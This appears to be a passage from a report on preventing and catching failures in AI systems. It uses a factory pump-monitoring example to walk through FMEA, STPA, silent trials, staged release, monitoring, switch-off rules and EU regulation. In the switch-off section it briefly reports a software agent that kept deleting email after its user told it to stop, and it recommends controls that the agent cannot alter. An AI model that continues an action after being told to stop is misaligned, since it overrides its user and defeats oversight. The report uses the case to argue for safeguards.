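A better target would have stopped the factory's agent from booking 5,000 hours of services a year. Managers who tracked total lost production would also have caught the mistake quickly, because the loss would have jumped from 20 hours a week to about 101 in the agent's first week. Specialists disagree about whether to put more effort into preventing faults while building a system or into catching and containing them once it is in use.

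### Prevent or catch

*Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) argues that most failures start in the data pipelines, rollout and operations around a model, so teams should invest in monitoring and in quick ways to undo changes. Vardhan gives no data, so this is one engineer's opinion. Critics of predictive optimization, such as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, want developers to justify a system before anyone uses it.

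A small calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose a fault has a chance $q$ of being in the system at launch and costs $c$ units a week until someone notices and fixes it, which takes $T$ weeks. The expected cost is

$$q \times c \times T$$

Halving $q$ saves as much as halving $T$, so a team should do whichever is cheaper. For some faults, only one of these is possible. If the factory monitors its model with the same log that the supervisor of line C fills in, it will never discover that he records filter changes as breakdowns, so it has to prevent that fault. But the builders can't stop the factory from buying a quieter make of pump next year, so they have to catch the effects. Prevention also matters more when a single failure could kill someone, because the harm is done by the time anyone notices.

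Developers put most of their effort into testing. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made AI models. Fourteen tested for failures and seven monitored inputs and outputs, but only three described working out, before building the software, who might be sensitive to its mistakes. The team also surveyed 86 practitioners, who rated irresponsible or unintended use the least important of eight concerns. Yet that category, which includes over-reliance on outputs, covered 30.9% of the 874 public incidents the team examined. Developers may therefore be neglecting how people use their systems, although the study doesn't show which precautions would have prevented those incidents.

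### Rating each way the pump system could fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way to look for faults in advance. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, the effect of each, and how they would notice it. They then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. A 10 for detection means almost nobody would notice the failure. Traditionally, they multiply the three ratings and deal with the highest product first. The ratings below are invented.

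| Cause | Failure and effect | Detection method | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | Model predicts replacements and misses every breakdown | Compare alarms with stoppage hours | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 | Change the target |
| Poor data | Line C logs filter changes as breakdowns, so the engineer visits the wrong pumps | Compare the log with spare parts used | 6 | 7 | 7 | 294 | Define "breakdown" and correct the log |
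| Bad settings | Threshold stays at 50%, so hardly any alarms go off | Count alarms each week | 8 | 5 | 2 | 80 | Set the threshold from the costs |
| Misread output | Engineer takes silence as proof of health and stops her rounds | Review inspection records | 5 | 8 | 6 | 240 | Keep the rounds and mark dead sensors |

The table is useful because it makes the team think about all four causes and name a way to detect each. The products of the ratings are less trustworthy because the ratings are ordinal, which means they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. If each extra point for occurrence stands for a threefold rise in frequency, a failure rated 7 is 27 times as common as one rated 4, but multiplying the ratings treats it as only 1.75 times as common.

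Small disagreements over ratings can also change the order. If a colleague rated the filter changes 6 for detectability instead of 7, their product would drop from 294 to 252, and the wrong target would become the top priority. The threshold's low product could also tempt the team to ignore a fault that takes only an hour to fix but would leave the factory with almost no alarms. For reasons like these, the American and German car industries' joint 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the product with a table that gives most weight to severity.

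Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI. They list 12 kinds of failure, from drifting data to agents that take unsafe actions, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. They also describe a failure that a part-by-part list could easily miss, because each part seems to have worked. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

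### Starting from unsafe actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work on system safety, starts with the losses people want to avoid. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. They then take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe if someone fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For the engineer's decision to stop a pump for service, the answers might be:

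| Way the action can be unsafe | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | A worn pump keeps running | A dead sensor looks like a healthy pump |
| Taken when it does harm | The engineer stops a sound pump during an urgent order | She reads a score of 80% as a probability |
| Taken too late | She schedules for Thursday a pump that seizes on Wednesday | Her instructions give her until Friday |
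| Ended too soon | She restarts a pump before the repair is finished | The alarm clears when the pump stops vibrating |

In the late inspection from the start of the pump example, no part was at fault. FMEA has no obvious row for this case, but analysts using STPA would find it because the method has them ask about timing. STPA would also have drawn attention to the one-second delay before Uber's test car could brake. It is weaker on faults hidden in the records, because analysts could draw an arrow from the shift log to the model without asking whether line C's entries are true. The FMEA table has a row for that fault, so a team with enough time should use both methods.

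### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the factory runs the finished model on live data from its pumps and records the model's alarms without showing them to the engineer. The builders can see how well the model performs on current data without anyone acting on its mistakes.

*The silent trial* reports the clearest measured result for any safeguard in this section. It tested a model for predicting which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format all differed from the development data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial data. The trial therefore allowed the researchers to find and correct the model's failure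 before it could affect patients. It covered only one model and did not measure whether the infants received better care.

A longer silent trial gives a more precise estimate of the share of breakdowns the model catches. The factory has about two breakdowns a week, so an eight-week trial would include about 16. If the model catches 80% of breakdowns, the estimate would have a standard error of 10 percentage points after eight weeks, compared with 4 after a full year with 100 breakdowns.

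In eight weeks, the factory would probably detect a collapse like the kidney model's, but not a drop from 80% to 70%. It would need 64 breakdowns, or 32 weeks, to reduce the standard error to 5 percentage points.

A silent trial can expose distribution shift, some kinds of leakage, and a threshold that produces too many alarms. It can't show how the engineer will react to alarms, because she never sees them. It also won't expose a wrong target if the builders score the trial against that target. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an outcome closely related to the one that matters, which for the factory would be stoppage hours instead of replacements. If the engineer services a pump on a hunch, nobody can tell whether a silent alarm for it was right, because the service may have prevented a breakdown.

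### Staged release

The next step is to show the alarms to only a few people at first. If the factory has four halls with 50 pumps each, it could begin with one hall for four weeks. The managers could see from 11 or 12 alarms whether the engineer understands them and has time to inspect the pumps. This is the first safeguard in the sequence that can reveal misread results.

A small release is a poor test for rare faults. One hall provides 200 pump-weeks in four weeks. If a fault appears once in 1,000 pump-weeks, the chance of seeing it at least once is

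$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

The factory could also use the release to measure whether the whole system helps, by choosing at random which two halls get it first. Suppose the system prevents 40% of breakdowns. After a year, the managers would expect about 30 breakdowns in the halls with the system and 50 in the others. The difference of 20 has a standard error of about 9, so even an effect this large would only just be distinguishable from chance. There is so little evidence about safeguards partly because they often prevent rare events, and a single organisation seldom has enough of these to measure the change.

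*AI as an intervention* also argues for randomized trials in medicine, which test whether patients do better, but accepts that the trials are expensive. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends silent evaluation as the second stage of introducing a system. Before the next stage, researchers should compare results across groups of patients and test the system on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. The guide offers expert advice and does not measure how many failures the stages prevent.

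Amsterdam's welfare pilot is the best evidence for trying a system on a small scale first. Live use exposed a bias that earlier tests had not shown, and the city then stopped the pilot. But a trial release can itself be badly configured, which Vardhan lists among the faults that teams miss when they test a model before launch.

### Monitoring when the truth arrives late

The factory learns within a week whether a pump broke down, but a lender may wait years to find out who repays. In the meantime, the lender can monitor the model's inputs, its scores, and how many applications it rejects. It can also regularly rerun a few cases with known answers, which Pan and colleagues call "sentinel" cases.

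The factory can start by counting alarms each week. It expects about 11.5. If alarms were independent, the standard deviation would be the square root of that number, about 3.4, and 22 or more alarms in a week would be a clear warning. But real events tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California. The variance of the monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo, and about three times for Pony AI. If the factory's alarms cluster as Waymo's events did, the standard deviation is about 4.8, and the threshold for a clear warning rises to 26 alarms.

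These counts can reveal data drift or a changed setting. They are much less likely to reveal concept drift, such as the switch to a new grease, because the temperatures and the alarm count may not change. In that case, only the outcomes will show that the alarms have become useless. The counts can also stay steady for years when the target is wrong.

Even outcomes that arrive quickly can mislead once people act on the alarms. Suppose the engineer inspects every flagged pump and prevents all 80 breakdowns the system predicts. The log will then show no breakdowns after an alarm and 20 without one, so pumps with alarms will look the safest. A model retrained on that log would learn that heavy vibration is harmless, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was. To avoid this, the mechanic should record what she finds when she opens each pump, and the builders should count an alarm as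 correct if she found a worn bearing.

### Switching the system off and reviewing incidents

Monitoring is of little use if nobody knows what to do when a measurement looks bad. A switch-off rule names the measurement that triggers it, the person who can switch the system off, and what people will do without the system. For the factory, the rule could be: "If alarms exceed the weekly limit, the shift manager turns the model off and the engineer goes back to full rounds."

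If a healthy system has a 1% chance of crossing the limit in any week, the factory has about a 39% chance of at least one needless shutdown in a 50-week year. Requiring two bad weeks in a row cuts that chance to about 0.5%, assuming weeks are independent, but lets a real fault last a week longer. A rule that switches the model off sooner makes sense if the engineer still does her rounds well, but if her skills have faded, switching it off could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

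For software agents, Pan and colleagues recommend responses that become stricter as the danger increases, from extra logging to pausing, asking a person, blocking the action and isolating the system. They want a separate program to enforce the limits, one that the agent can't alter. The agent that kept deleting email after its user told it to stop is a good argument for that design. Still, the case for switch-off rules rests on expert judgement and on incidents like that one, not on a comparison of organisations with and without them. Such rules work best against sudden changes, such as a bad setting that floods the engineer with alarms, but a wrong target would never trigger them.

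An incident review after a failure can uncover what measurements don't record, especially what the operator saw and believed. Engineers call the formal version a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Staff report each failure, investigators look for causes, someone fixes them, and the team checks whether failures become less common. The method misses failures that nobody reports, which often include bad labels.

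A drop in failures after a repair doesn't always show that the repair worked. If missed breakdowns fall from 20 one year to 14 the next, the difference of 6 has a standard error of about 5.8, so it could be chance. In the self-driving records, Waymo's events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after Pan and colleagues allowed for clustering, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement. The researchers also needed each company's mileage, because raw counts ranked the companies differently from rates per mile. An incident log should therefore record how much people used the system as well as how often it failed.

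### What the law and the standards require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal duties, most of which apply only to "high-risk" systems. Its data rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*, require developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, look for harmful biases, and identify gaps. Stating these assumptions could also expose a bad proxy, since a team would have to explain why healthcare costs measure health. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) restates the requirement that data be relevant and representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose.

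Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, overrule it and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay if technical standards are late. Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the duties only if their design changes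 significantly afterwards. However, developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Most of this would probably not apply to the pump factory. Under the Omnibus, a system that only improves efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. If a seized pump could scald a worker, the system might count as a safety component. Even then, machinery now falls under separate rules, to which the European Commission must add matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems by 2 September 2027. The main duties don't apply yet, so nobody can know whether they reduce failures.

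Several voluntary documents cover similar ground:

- The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers all four causes in general terms, including the means to switch a system off.
- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent auditors can certify that it meets them. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process, not that its pump model works.
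- The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality for machine learning. Its parts include measures of quality and requirements for managing it. They could help the factory check its log but would not tell it which target to choose.
- TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of medical prediction models. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether such a study is biased and whether it applies to their own patients.

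Gao and colleagues think that frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 are often too general for developers to act on, and six of their 16 interviewees had trouble putting risk policies into practice. Checklists also work only if people use them.

The evidence for whole-system safeguards is thin even in medicine, where researchers study them most. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* maps the research on testing and monitoring after development instead of calculating an average effect, because the studies vary so much. At least one good before-and-after result supports the use of a silent trial. The evidence that FMEA, STPA, switch-off rules and management standards reduce failures in AI systems is still mainly expert opinion and experience in other industries.

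### An order for a team with little time

A team building a new system could work in this order, which starts with checks that take little effort and checks that find faults later steps would miss.

1. **Write down the task, including who must act and by when.** This takes half a day. It comes first because a silent trial or monitoring can look perfect when the target is wrong.
2. **Check 50 recorded breakdowns by hand.** With the clerks' 2% error rate, about 33 of the 50 would be false, whereas a random sample of 50 weeks would contain only about one such error. While checking, the team can also ask when each input became available.
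3. **Set the threshold and count the alarms it would have produced last year.** This takes an hour and shows whether the engineer could inspect them all.
4. **Run a silent trial for eight weeks.** It needs little work once it is set up, and it can find a collapse that no test on old records would show.
5. **Agree on a switch-off rule, then release the system in one hall.** The rule has to come first because people find it harder to stop a project after they have announced its success. The engineer should note her own view of each pump before she sees the alarm.
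6. **Keep a weekly count of alarms, findings and missed breakdowns, and review every serious miss.** The factory will change its pumps, staff and suppliers, so the earlier results will gradually stop applying.

If people suspect a fault in a running system and the fault could hurt someone, the team should switch the system off before investigating. The team should start with the fastest checks. Looking for dead sensors, a changed threshold or a jump in the alarm count takes a few hours. If these checks find nothing, the team should compare the log with the mechanics' findings before spending weeks on a new target or model.
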